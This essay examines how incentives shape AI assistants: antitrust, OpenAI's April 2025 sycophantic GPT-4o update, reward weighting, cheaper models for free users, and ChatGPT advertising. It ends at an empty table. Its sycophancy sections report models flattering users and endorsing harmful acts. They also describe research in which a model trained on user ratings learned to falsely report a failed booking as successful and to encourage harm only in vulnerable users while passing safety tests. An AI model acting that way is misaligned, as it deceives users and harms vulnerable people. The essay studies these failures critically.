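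Cases about older free products can affect AI because a company may use its position in the market for one of those products to promote its AI assistant. A company that pays phone makers to make its search engine the default could also pay them to install its assistant and no one else's. The owner of a messaging app that nearly everyone in a country uses could allow only its own assistant in the app. Many people would then use that assistant without comparing it with another. A court can forbid an exclusive contract or order a company to admit rival assistants to its app, and it doesn't have to measure how good any assistant's answers are to do so.

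A monopoly case against an assistant's provider would be harder, because the substitutes depend on the task. Any cooking website can substitute for an assistant when someone wants a recipe, but only a few other agents may be able to do a day's programming. To identify substitutes, an agency could copy List's experiment by paying people to use ChatGPT less, or study what they do when it goes offline. Time spent would be a poor measure of market share, because an agent that takes twenty minutes to book a trip would get a larger share than one that takes two. Counting completed tasks would be better, but a task can be anything from a one-line question to a week of work.

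Bias creates a more basic problem for the hypothetical monopolist test, which works only when users can see the loss. Suppose an assistant with 2% of users starts recommending hotels that pay it commission, and its users pay $10 a night more than they needed to. If they don't notice, they won't leave, and the change is profitable. Applied mechanically, the test would treat this assistant as a market of its own and its provider as a monopolist, even though users could switch to a dozen other assistants in a minute.

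Competition can even reward hidden bias. Suppose two providers of free assistants each have $1 a month per user to spend on computing. One starts taking commissions that bias its assistant's advice, and uses the extra dollar per user they bring in to double its usage limits. People can see the limits but not the bias, so they move to the biased assistant, and the other provider has to take commissions too or lose users. More competitors would increase this pressure unless some of them could prove to users that their advice was better.

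Antitrust law can therefore help when users know that an agent serves them badly but have no better alternative. Blocking a merger or an exclusive deal may keep a better agent available to them. But giving biased advice doesn't break antitrust law if the provider is small, or if it is a monopolist that won its position with a better product. Changing what such an agent recommends would take a rule about the advice itself, such as the duty of loyalty that US investment advisers owe their clients.

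## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: training on user approval

An assistant can give bad advice even when no merchant pays for it. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT carried no ads at the time, and the flattery came at least partly from training that rewarded the model for replies users liked.

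### How the update went wrong

OpenAI published two explanations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training in more detail.

OpenAI improves its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated kinds of reply more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight on each signal affects how the model behaves.

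The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor replies that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

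Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests, and the results looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their behavior with everyone else's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four of them said users preferred the replies of one candidate version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

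The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH seemed off. According to three employees, the team set up a chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder account, in which some testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI gave the numbers more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update. It had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

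Users noticed the change right away. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Other replies were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for a user who posed as someone with an eating disorder and asked for them. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

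The previous version, from March, had the same problem to a lesser degree, but OpenAI wanted to keep its gains in math, science and coding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. The new thumbs-up reward is therefore unlikely to have been the only cause, but adding it may still have been unwise. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

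### Why rewards favor what is easy to measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains how rewarding one task can damage performance on another. In its example, a teacher whose pay depends on students' test scores may spend more time on the basic skills that tests cover and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Critics of such schemes prefer a fixed salary, and the paper's model shows the conditions under which a fixed salary is better.

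In the model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for whatever it can measure. Suppose a builder will willingly work eight hours a day for a fixed wage and divide the time however the homeowner asks. The homeowner can measure speed but not quality, and the value of the job is the hours spent on quality multiplied by the hours spent on speed. With four hours on each, the value is 4 × 4 = 16. If the homeowner adds a bonus for speed, the builder might work nine hours but spend all of them on speed. The value would then fall to 9 × 0 = 0, so the homeowner does best by paying no bonus.

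This result depends on the two tasks competing for the same time. When measurement is exact, the general rule for the best bonus is:

bonus = value of the measured task − (value of the unmeasured task × effort it loses)

The values are for one more hour of each task, and the last term is the effort taken from the unmeasured task for each hour added to the measured one. Suppose an extra hour is worth $30 on basic skills and $40 on creative thinking. If each extra hour on basics takes half an hour from creative thinking, the best bonus is $30 minus half of $40, or $10 an hour. If it takes a full hour, the result is minus $10, so even a small bonus does harm. But if teaching the basics makes creative thinking easier to teach, and each extra hour on basics adds half an hour to creative thinking, the best bonus rises to $50.

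The comparison with workers is loose, because a language model doesn't get tired or want a bonus, but the same tradeoff arises in training when the most accurate reply isn't the most pleasing one. In coding, a reply that works usually pleases the user too, so rewarding approval also encourages replies that work. Accuracy and approval are more likely to conflict in personal advice.

Suppose someone asks whether to put their savings into a café. Reply A points out that the rent is higher than the likely sales. Reply B praises the idea and offers to write a menu. A scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.6 for approval, while B scores 0.5 and 0.8. If *w* is the weight on approval, the total score is:

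score = (1 − *w*) × accuracy + *w* × approval

A scores 0.4 higher than B on accuracy, and B scores 0.2 higher than A on approval. If approval has weight *w* and accuracy has weight 1 − *w*, B wins when 0.2*w* is greater than 0.4(1 − *w*), which means *w* must be above 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.2), or about 0.67. Approval would have to count for more than two-thirds of the score for B to win, which seems safe.

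But the scoring system may lack information about local rents and may rate both replies as reasonable. If A scores only 0.05 higher on accuracy, B gets the higher total score once *w* passes 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.2), or 0.20. When the system is worse at measuring accuracy, a smaller weight on approval is enough to reward the worse reply.

The same numbers show how changes that look harmless alone can do damage together. Suppose the weight on approval starts at 0.12.

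| Change | Weight on approval | Weight at which B wins | Higher-scoring reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.20 | A |
| More weight on thumbs-up ratings | 0.18 | 0.20 | A |
| Memory lets B praise the user's earlier plans, raising its approval to 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.14 | A |
| Both | 0.18 | 0.14 | B |

OpenAI hasn't published its real weights, so this illustrates its explanation but doesn't confirm it.

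Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also suggests two remedies. An employer can find a way to measure the neglected task, which makes it safer to reward the measured one, and it can forbid some behavior outright instead of discouraging it through pay. OpenAI adopted versions of both by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promising to block releases over problems with a model's behavior, even when A/B tests look good.

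### Do people prefer the worse advice?

The café example assumes that people like flattering advice even when it is bad for them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this. It first measured how often 11 models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. It also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

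When the models clearly took a side on statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they endorsed the act 47% of the time. A typical model took a clear side on about 1,400 of the 6,560 statements, so it explicitly endorsed the act in roughly one in ten of all the statements.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a sycophantic model, which endorsed their behavior, or one that didn't. Compared with the other group, those who got the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the model's replies 9% higher in quality and their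 likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

These participants seem not to have recognized the flattery, since they often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In another experiment, the researchers told some people that a reply came from an AI and others that the same reply came from a person. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery influenced them just as much. This is a reason to doubt that general warnings about AI will increase scrutiny.

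The experiments leave some doubt about how much harm sycophancy does. The researchers compared models that endorsed people's behavior with models that disapproved of it, but included no neutral model, so some of the 25% gap may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. Nobody independently judged the real conflicts either, so some participants may have been right to feel confident. The 13% is a difference in ratings on a seven-point scale after one conversation, so it doesn't mean that 13% more people would return. But together with HH's results among real users, this difference is strong evidence that flattery increases use.

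The 49% figure is for an older generation of models, including GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its successor, GPT-5, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found that GPT-5 recognized mental health problems better than GPT-4o but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

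OpenAI has continued to adjust ChatGPT's manner. According to its *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…", which encourages users to send another message. In August OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false premises. These notes describe what OpenAI intended. Finding out how much sycophancy remains would require repeating Cheng and colleagues' tests on current models.

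### Learning whom to manipulate

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that training on user ratings could produce worse behavior than flattery. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and trained it further on ratings from users simulated by another model. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training.

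In one of their tests, a model acting as an agent tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error. The simulated users couldn't see what the tool had done, and they gave bad ratings when the model told them about the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of going. Real users of agents are in a similar position, since they often rate the work before they can tell whether the agent did it properly.

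In another test, simulated users discussed problems such as drug use with the model as if it were a therapist. Only 2% of them rewarded it for encouraging harmful behavior, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in that 2% and to give everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers report that this also happened when the descriptions didn't say that the users were gullible.

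A company could easily miss this in an A/B test. Suppose a new version raises approval from 60% to 90% among the vulnerable 2% and changes nothing for other users. Average approval rises by 0.6 percentage points, which looks like a small improvement. Two percent of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025 would have been 10 million.

Standard safety tests also missed it. The model that targeted the 2% scored the same on tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to prevent the harmful behavior, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but in the booking test the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead steered more users away from making them.

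The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, and their simulated users were sometimes unrealistic. The largest model they tested had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. So the results show that this kind of training can teach a model to target vulnerable people, but not that ChatGPT learned to do so. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. Among hundreds of millions of users, some would have had a crisis anyway, so these cases don't show how often the chatbot was the cause.

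### Return rates as a target

Thumbs-up ratings influenced how OpenAI trained HH, and return rates influenced its decision to release it. OpenAI has paid attention to usage figures since early 2023, when it hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told the Times that this was controversial among researchers, who didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

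OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the measure by saying that people return to a product because it is useful. That is often true. A return rate is also harder to manipulate than a thumbs-up, because people have time to discover that an answer was wrong before deciding whether to come back. OpenAI has pledged not to optimize for time spent, but that is a different measure from how often people return.

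OpenAI and MIT researchers followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely people may use ChatGPT more. Even so, a company can't assume that its most frequent users are the ones it helps most.

In October 2025, Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all employees. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. One goal in an accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In this case, competition gave OpenAI a reason to make the chatbot more appealing, though it might protect users from flaws they can see.

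### Cheaper models for free users

A provider can also get more from free users by spending less on them. GPT-5, released in August 2025, automatically sent some questions to a reasoning model, which takes longer and uses more computing because it works through a problem step by step before it answers. On December 11, OpenAI stopped this automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to ChatGPT Go, who paid about $5 a month. They now got a faster model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected "Thinking" from a menu.

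Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed the change to cost-cutting and predicted that many people wouldn't notice which model they were using. OpenAI said the change was meant "to maximize choice", but it also wrote that people could "still" select the reasoning model, so the change didn't give them a new option. It changed the answer people got if they didn't select a model. Saving money is therefore the more plausible motive, although some users had disliked the automatic switching.

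OpenAI can save money by making the fast model the default. Suppose, using invented costs, that a fast answer costs 0.1 cents and a reasoned one 2 cents, and a user asks 100 questions a month. If OpenAI sends 10 of them to the reasoning model, the month's answers cost 29 cents. If the user has to choose the reasoning model and does so only once, they cost about 12 cents, which saves the company 17 cents.

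Now suppose that worse answers make 1% of users leave.

| Plan | Monthly revenue per user | Average revenue lost if 1% leave | Saving per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, with ads | 8 cents | Less than 0.1 cents | 17 cents |
| Go | $5 | 5 cents | 17 cents |
| Plus | $20 | 20 cents | 17 cents |

The change pays off for free and Go users but not for Plus subscribers, which matches OpenAI's choice of who received it. The eight cents is the earlier rough estimate of advertising revenue for 2026, and free users brought in no advertising revenue in December 2025. They still had value as possible subscribers and as evidence of growth for investors, so the table understates the cost of losing them. However, that extra value would have to be very large to change the result.

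OpenAI has continued to give different models to different plans. In March 2026, free and Go users who selected "Thinking" got GPT-5.4 mini, which most paying users got only after using up their allowance of the full model. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the October 2026 release gave free and Go users GPT-6 Luna, while Plus and higher plans got GPT-6 Sol.

Giving free users a weaker model doesn't create the kind of conflict of interest that sponsored items do, because OpenAI doesn't gain from wrong answers. Free users are also better off with a weaker model than with nothing. But they may have more reason than subscribers to check their answers, and users who don't know which model answered can't adjust for its quality.

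Products guided by users' preferences can also favor speed over accuracy. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 because it had observed that "users prefer faster responses". OpenAI says such changes balance speed and quality, based on experiments. Users notice every ten-second wait but notice a missed error only if they check, so their preferences will tend to favor speed.

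### Would a subscription prevent flattery?

A price of zero helps explain why OpenAI gives free users cheaper models, but it explains the flattery much less well. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for paying users as well as free ones, and the update came before OpenAI sold any ads. Cheng and colleagues found sycophancy in models from many companies with different ways of making money.

Companies that charge subscriptions also need people to come back. Suppose 90% of subscribers renew each month, so the average subscriber stays for 10 months (1 ÷ 0.10). If flattery raises the renewal rate to 91%, the average becomes about 11.1 months (1 ÷ 0.09), which at $20 a month brings in an extra $22 per subscriber. The same improvement for a free user who sees ads would bring in about nine cents, so a provider has far more to gain per person from flattering those who pay.

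The events after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o support this argument. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reported that customers mourned the loss of older models that had served them as therapists and friends. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back, but only for paying users, according to The Decoder. Some of them probably missed its warmth or writing style rather than its flattery, but OpenAI was still charging for access to a model it knew was too agreeable.

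Payment might improve an agent when buyers can check its results. A company that pays for a coding agent will notice when the code fails, and can cancel. Someone who asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their brother may never learn that the advice was bad, even if they paid for it. Paying could even make matters worse if people give more weight to advice they have paid for, as students did in Gino's experiments.

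OpenAI could test whether price matters by comparing HH's results for free users and subscribers. If flattery raised return rates equally in both groups, charging for the assistant would do little to discourage it. OpenAI hasn't published separate results for the two groups.

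## ChatGPT's advertising since 2026

ChatGPT carried no ads during the flattery episode of April 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026). The center also reports that internal OpenAI documents later projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a test of ads in the United States. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the plan, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the first stages, and *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) describes a later picture format.

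| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 16 | OpenAI announces its plan and five principles for ads |
| February 9 | The first ads appear, for logged-in US adults on the Free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan |
| March 26 | OpenAI announces pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand |
| May 5 | Businesses can start buying ads directly and paying per click |
| August | Ads launch in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, and direct sales open across Europe, India, the Middle East and North Africa |
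| October 5 | OpenAI announces a US test of picture-based ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image |

OpenAI's list of countries had grown to 63 by September 24 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*).

EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported the latest revenue figures from OpenAI's chief financial officer. Friar said ads were earning $2 billion a year before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, on November 30. These rates scale up recent sales to a full year, so a shopping peak inflates them. With 1.2 billion weekly users, the lower rate comes to about 14 cents a month per user and the higher one to 21 cents, up from eight cents in August. Even at the higher rate, ads would cover only about a fifth of the cost of a user's computing, estimated earlier at nearly a dollar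 a month.

### Five promises

OpenAI's January announcement listed five principles. They differ a great deal in how easily an outsider can check them.

| Principle | What OpenAI promises | Where evidence could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Mission alignment | Ads serve to make AI more accessible | What free users get with and without ads |
| Answer independence | Ads don't influence answers, and they are separate and clearly labeled | The screen itself, and the same questions asked with ads on and off |
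| Conversation privacy | Advertisers don't see conversations, and OpenAI never sells them user data | Advertisers' reports and network traffic |
| Choice and control | Users can turn off personalization, clear their ad data and always find some way to avoid ads | The settings |
| Long-term value | OpenAI doesn't optimize for time spent, and puts trust and user experience ahead of revenue | Mostly OpenAI's internal targets and experiments |

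### How an ad reaches a conversation

An advertiser supplies a headline, a description, a picture and a link. It can also add a "context hint", a note about the conversations in which its product would be relevant. *LLM Ads Explained* (2026) puts the limit for this note at 280 characters. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, says the system compares all this with the current conversation. If the user has left personalization on, the system also uses their wider ChatGPT activity, such as past chats and reactions to earlier ads.

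In October, OpenAI described a custom language model that matches ads to ChatGPT conversations. The model interprets what a person wants over several turns and runs the auction for the ad space, as Osmundson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. Someone who asks about tents and later mentions two children and a small car could therefore get an ad for a compact family tent.

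OpenAI calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". It hasn't published the formula, but auctions of this type usually work like this:

score = bid × relevance

price = runner-up's score ÷ winner's relevance

Suppose a tent maker bids $3 a click with a relevance of 0.8, and a car dealer bids $4 with a relevance of 0.5. The tent maker wins by 2.4 to 2.0 and pays 2.0 ÷ 0.8, or $2.50, if the user clicks. The car dealer would have won with any bid above $4.80. An advertiser with a less relevant ad can therefore still win, but only by bidding more. In February OpenAI had said only that it would show the most relevant ad first.

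The winning ad appears below the answer with a label. OpenAI shows no ads to people who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18. At launch it also kept ads away from sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. These limits cost OpenAI money, since health questions are common. Fortune (2026) cites an OpenAI survey in which three in five Americans said they had recently used AI for questions about health.

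OpenAI described the topic rule as a rule for the test, though, and said it would "expand responsibly as safeguards mature". The boundaries of the excluded topics are also unclear. WeightWatchers was one of the advertisers whose results OpenAI promoted in October, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Someone who asks for low-calorie recipes may well be worried about their weight, even though a request for recipes isn't a health question.

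Two outside companies, IAS and DoubleVerify, are starting to check where the ads appear. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot*, reported that IAS was offering these checks only to a handpicked group of advertisers, with no date for wider access. Both companies work for advertisers, who want to keep their brands away from embarrassing conversations. Some of the same checks would also benefit users in vulnerable moments, but nobody in the pilot represents those users.

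### What advertisers learn

OpenAI gives advertisers totals, such as the number of views and clicks, but no access to chats or personal details. If a user messages an advertiser through an ad, OpenAI says the advertiser sees only those messages.

In *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026), OpenAI described tools that also count what people do after they click. One is a "pixel", code on the advertiser's website that reports purchases and sign-ups. Another feature, custom audiences, usually lets an advertiser supply a list of its customers for the platform to match with its users. Both give OpenAI more information about people. This is compatible with the promise not to sell data to advertisers, because that promise covers only data going from OpenAI to advertisers.

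Advertisers can also learn something about a user's conversation from a click, because they can add tracking codes to their links. Suppose a travel company writes a hint about people taking a first holiday after a divorce, and gives that ad its own code. When a visitor arrives with the code, the company can guess what the visitor was discussing without reading the conversation. OpenAI says it has guardrails against narrow targeting, and an auditor could test them by buying ads with increasingly specific hints.

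Companies other than advertisers might also receive user data. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found popular assistants sharing user data with companies such as Meta, Google and TikTok for advertising and analytics. The assistants included ChatGPT and Claude, which shows no ads.

### The price of refusing

OpenAI lets Free users turn ads off if they accept fewer free messages a day. Go subscribers don't have this option, so to avoid ads they must upgrade to Plus, which costs about $12 more, or cancel their subscription.

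Turning off personalization only partly opts a user out. OpenAI then stops using other chats and past reactions to ads, but still matches ads to the current conversation. The Standard-Examiner, a Utah newspaper, points out that ads can even appear in temporary chats, which ChatGPT doesn't save.

Refusing ads on the Free plan lowers the user's usage limit, whereas Meta's original offer in Europe charged people money to refuse them. Someone who asks three questions a day and never reaches the limit loses nothing by refusing. If they know about the option and keep the ads, their choice comes close to real consent. Someone who relies on ChatGPT all day loses much more by refusing.

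Whether the loss of messages is reasonable depends on its size. Suppose a user's ads bring in 21 cents a month and a fast answer costs 0.1 cents, the invented figure used earlier. OpenAI could then make up for the lost ad revenue by cutting about 210 messages a month, or seven a day. A much larger cut would penalize the user for refusing ads.

Users also have to find the option. The Standard-Examiner's instructions direct them to Settings, then "Ads controls", then a button for changing plan. People who don't want to pay for a plan have little reason to press that button, so some users who see ads may not know they can refuse them for free. OpenAI hasn't said in its announcements how many people have opted out.

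### Do ads influence the answers?

*The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* (Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa, August 2026) provides the most detailed outside evidence. The researchers created 91 fake accounts to represent people with different incomes and ethnic backgrounds, and ran 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations. They collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, roughly three for every hundred conversations. Ads were more common in conversations about buying something, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite the study for a rate of 10–14% in sessions about product recommendations. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* also describes the study, and three of the researchers discuss it in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026).

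The ads were clearly separate from the answers, and most promoted a company rather than a particular product. This supports the part of OpenAI's promise that anyone can check by looking at the screen. It doesn't show whether the ads affected the answers above them or how well users notice ad labels.

Researchers could run a better test by using OpenAI's ad opt-out. They could ask the same shopping questions from free accounts with ads and free accounts with ads turned off, and count how often the answers in each group recommend advertisers' products. Comparing free accounts with Plus accounts would be less useful because the two plans use different models.

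The test would need many answers, since ChatGPT's recommendations vary so much. If an advertiser's product appears in 20% of answers without ads, researchers would need about 290 answers from each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 30%, and about 6,500 to detect a rise to 22%. Lurie and colleagues ran enough conversations to show that a test this large is feasible. But if OpenAI trained its model to favor advertisers in general, the bias would appear in both groups and the test would miss it.

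Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues measured how much the recommendations vary. In September 2026 they submitted 117 real shopping questions three times each to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google Search. They also sent the questions to ChatGPT and Gemini through the APIs that software developers use. They collected 1,536 responses in all.

| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Google's AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
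| States a first-person preference, such as "my pick" | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Calls some product the "best" | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Average overlap between products when asked again | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.42 |

The first two rows cover only answers that recommended something. The overlap is the number of products two answers share, divided by the number of different products across the two. If two answers each list five products and share two, the overlap is 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25. ChatGPT's measured overlap was 0.18, but the true figure is somewhat higher because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

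ChatGPT therefore tends to give confident personal picks that often change when someone repeats the question. That is a reason to check its advice, but not evidence that ads shaped it. The researchers used ChatGPT without logging in, and OpenAI shows ads only to logged-in users. The researchers also didn't compare answers from before and after OpenAI introduced ads. The confident style could have come from training on user approval, for example.

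Audits of what ChatGPT shows consumers have to use the consumer product, even though testing through the API would be much easier. In the study, the API and the website shared an average of only 12% of the sites they cited in response to identical questions.

### Time spent and trust

Outsiders can't see any result that would show whether OpenAI is keeping its promise about time spent. Long conversations might mean that OpenAI is trying to prolong them, or that people find them useful. The evidence would be in the measures OpenAI uses to choose which version of a model to release, as it did with HH.

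Advertising gives OpenAI a reason to want longer conversations, because users who leave after one good answer never see the ads that would have come later. Similarweb's *How ChatGPT Ads Are Reshaping Paid Search* found that 66.3% of ads appeared at the user's second prompt or later. This doesn't show that later prompts are more likely to attract ads, since if ads were spread evenly over a four-prompt conversation, 75% would appear after the first prompt.

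European law may soon let some outsiders see OpenAI's internal evidence. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note. OpenAI must now assess risks to consumers, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. An auditor who could see which measures OpenAI uses in its experiments could test the promise about time spent much better than someone who sees only what ChatGPT displays.

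On March 26, six and a half weeks after the launch, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and low rates of people dismissing ads. It didn't say what the metrics were, how large a change they could detect or whether it had compared people who saw ads with similar people who didn't. In August it wrote, again without figures, that its measures of trust had "remained strong", which is a weaker claim because a measure can fall a little and still be strong.

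Stable trust also doesn't show that the answers are unbiased, because trust wouldn't change if ads had begun to bias them and nobody had noticed. Measuring trust can show whether ads annoy people or make them suspicious, but not whether their trust is justified.

Dismissals are also a poor measure of annoyance, because many people ignore ads instead of closing them, and others block them. Adblock Plus (2026) counted about 25 million blocked ChatGPT ads between April 30 and August 17, including 2.8 million in the last week. Blocking was still rare, since ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users and that week's count was fewer than one blocked ad for every 300 of them.

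### Wider access

OpenAI's main argument for ads is that they let people use better AI without paying. At the World Economic Forum in January, Friar said OpenAI's mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay" (Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026)).

The economics support part of this. Someone who can't afford $8 a month can still bring in 21 cents through ads, a sum too small to bill. Ads can therefore raise money from hundreds of millions of people who will never subscribe, some of whom will also find an ad useful.

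ChatGPT was free for more than three years before it had ads, so the benefit of the ads is only the difference they make, such as higher limits, better models or a free plan that lasts longer. A public record of usage limits before and after the ads launched would help to test OpenAI's promise of "fewer usage limits". Nobody appears to have published an independent estimate of how much free users have gained.

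Users seem willing to accept ads in exchange for free access. In a poll of 409 users by the research company Forrester, 83% said they would keep using free AI services with ads and 6% said they would switch to a paid one (*What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*). As with tracking, this doesn't show how many would choose ads if they could refuse them without paying.

Lurie and colleagues found that accounts representing poorer neighborhoods were more likely to get ads. For every additional $1,000 of median household income, the odds of seeing an ad were multiplied by 0.98. If one neighborhood's median income is $50,000 higher than another's, its odds are therefore about 0.36 times as high (0.98⁵⁰), though the figure could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.47 because 0.98 is rounded. The study found no significant link with race, but its sample was too small to rule one out.

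The researchers can't explain the income pattern. It may reflect differences in the fake accounts' conversations or in the places advertisers targeted, rather than OpenAI targeting poorer people. If the pattern holds for real users, it adds to a gap that the plans already create, because people with more money can more easily pay for Plus and see no ads. A defender of ads could reply that poorer people also gain the most from a free service.

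### When ads become a larger business

Critics worry less about the first ads than about what OpenAI will do once it depends on them. The University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) asks whether voluntary safeguards will hold once advertising is central to the business.

Advertising is not yet central to OpenAI's business. The company has projected about $35 billion of revenue for 2026, and even at the post-Cyber Monday rate of $3 billion a year, ads would bring in less than a tenth of that. For now, this gives OpenAI a financial reason not to let advertisers influence answers, provided that users would find out. Suppose that doing so would double its ad revenue, but that the discovery would drive away 10% of its other business. OpenAI would gain $3 billion and lose about $3.2 billion. If ads already earned $15 billion, it would gain $15 billion, and the loss would be no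 larger.

OpenAI could be tempted to make small changes to ChatGPT's answers that increase ad clicks. It recommends that advertisers start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. At $3 a click, the whole $3 billion in revenue would take a billion clicks a year, less than one for each weekly user. At that price, one more click per user per year would more than double the revenue. Slightly longer buying guides, or answers that leave the final choice open, might be enough to produce that extra click.

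OpenAI has moved toward charging advertisers for results. The first advertisers paid for views, but by the end of August OpenAI reported that most campaigns used bidding for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases. It also planned to let businesses interact with users "in more native ways". In advertising, "native" usually means that an ad resembles the content around it, which would make the separation that Lurie and colleagues observed harder to maintain.

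The Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* cites a similar argument about search from Google's founders. In 1998, Sergey Brin and Larry Page warned that search engines funded by advertising would favor advertisers over users. Google went on to build its business on ads, so a company can understand this conflict of interest and still accept it.

OpenAI's promises have some legal force because US and European law forbid companies from misleading consumers. OpenAI would take a serious risk if it let ads influence answers while denying it. The law does much less to stop it from changing the promise. OpenAI could announce that some answers now include paid recommendations, and many people would keep using the service under the new terms.

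### What other companies do

Other AI companies have set different limits on advertising. The positions below come mainly from the official documents that Qiu and Mei collected in May 2026.

| Service | Position on ads |
|---|---|
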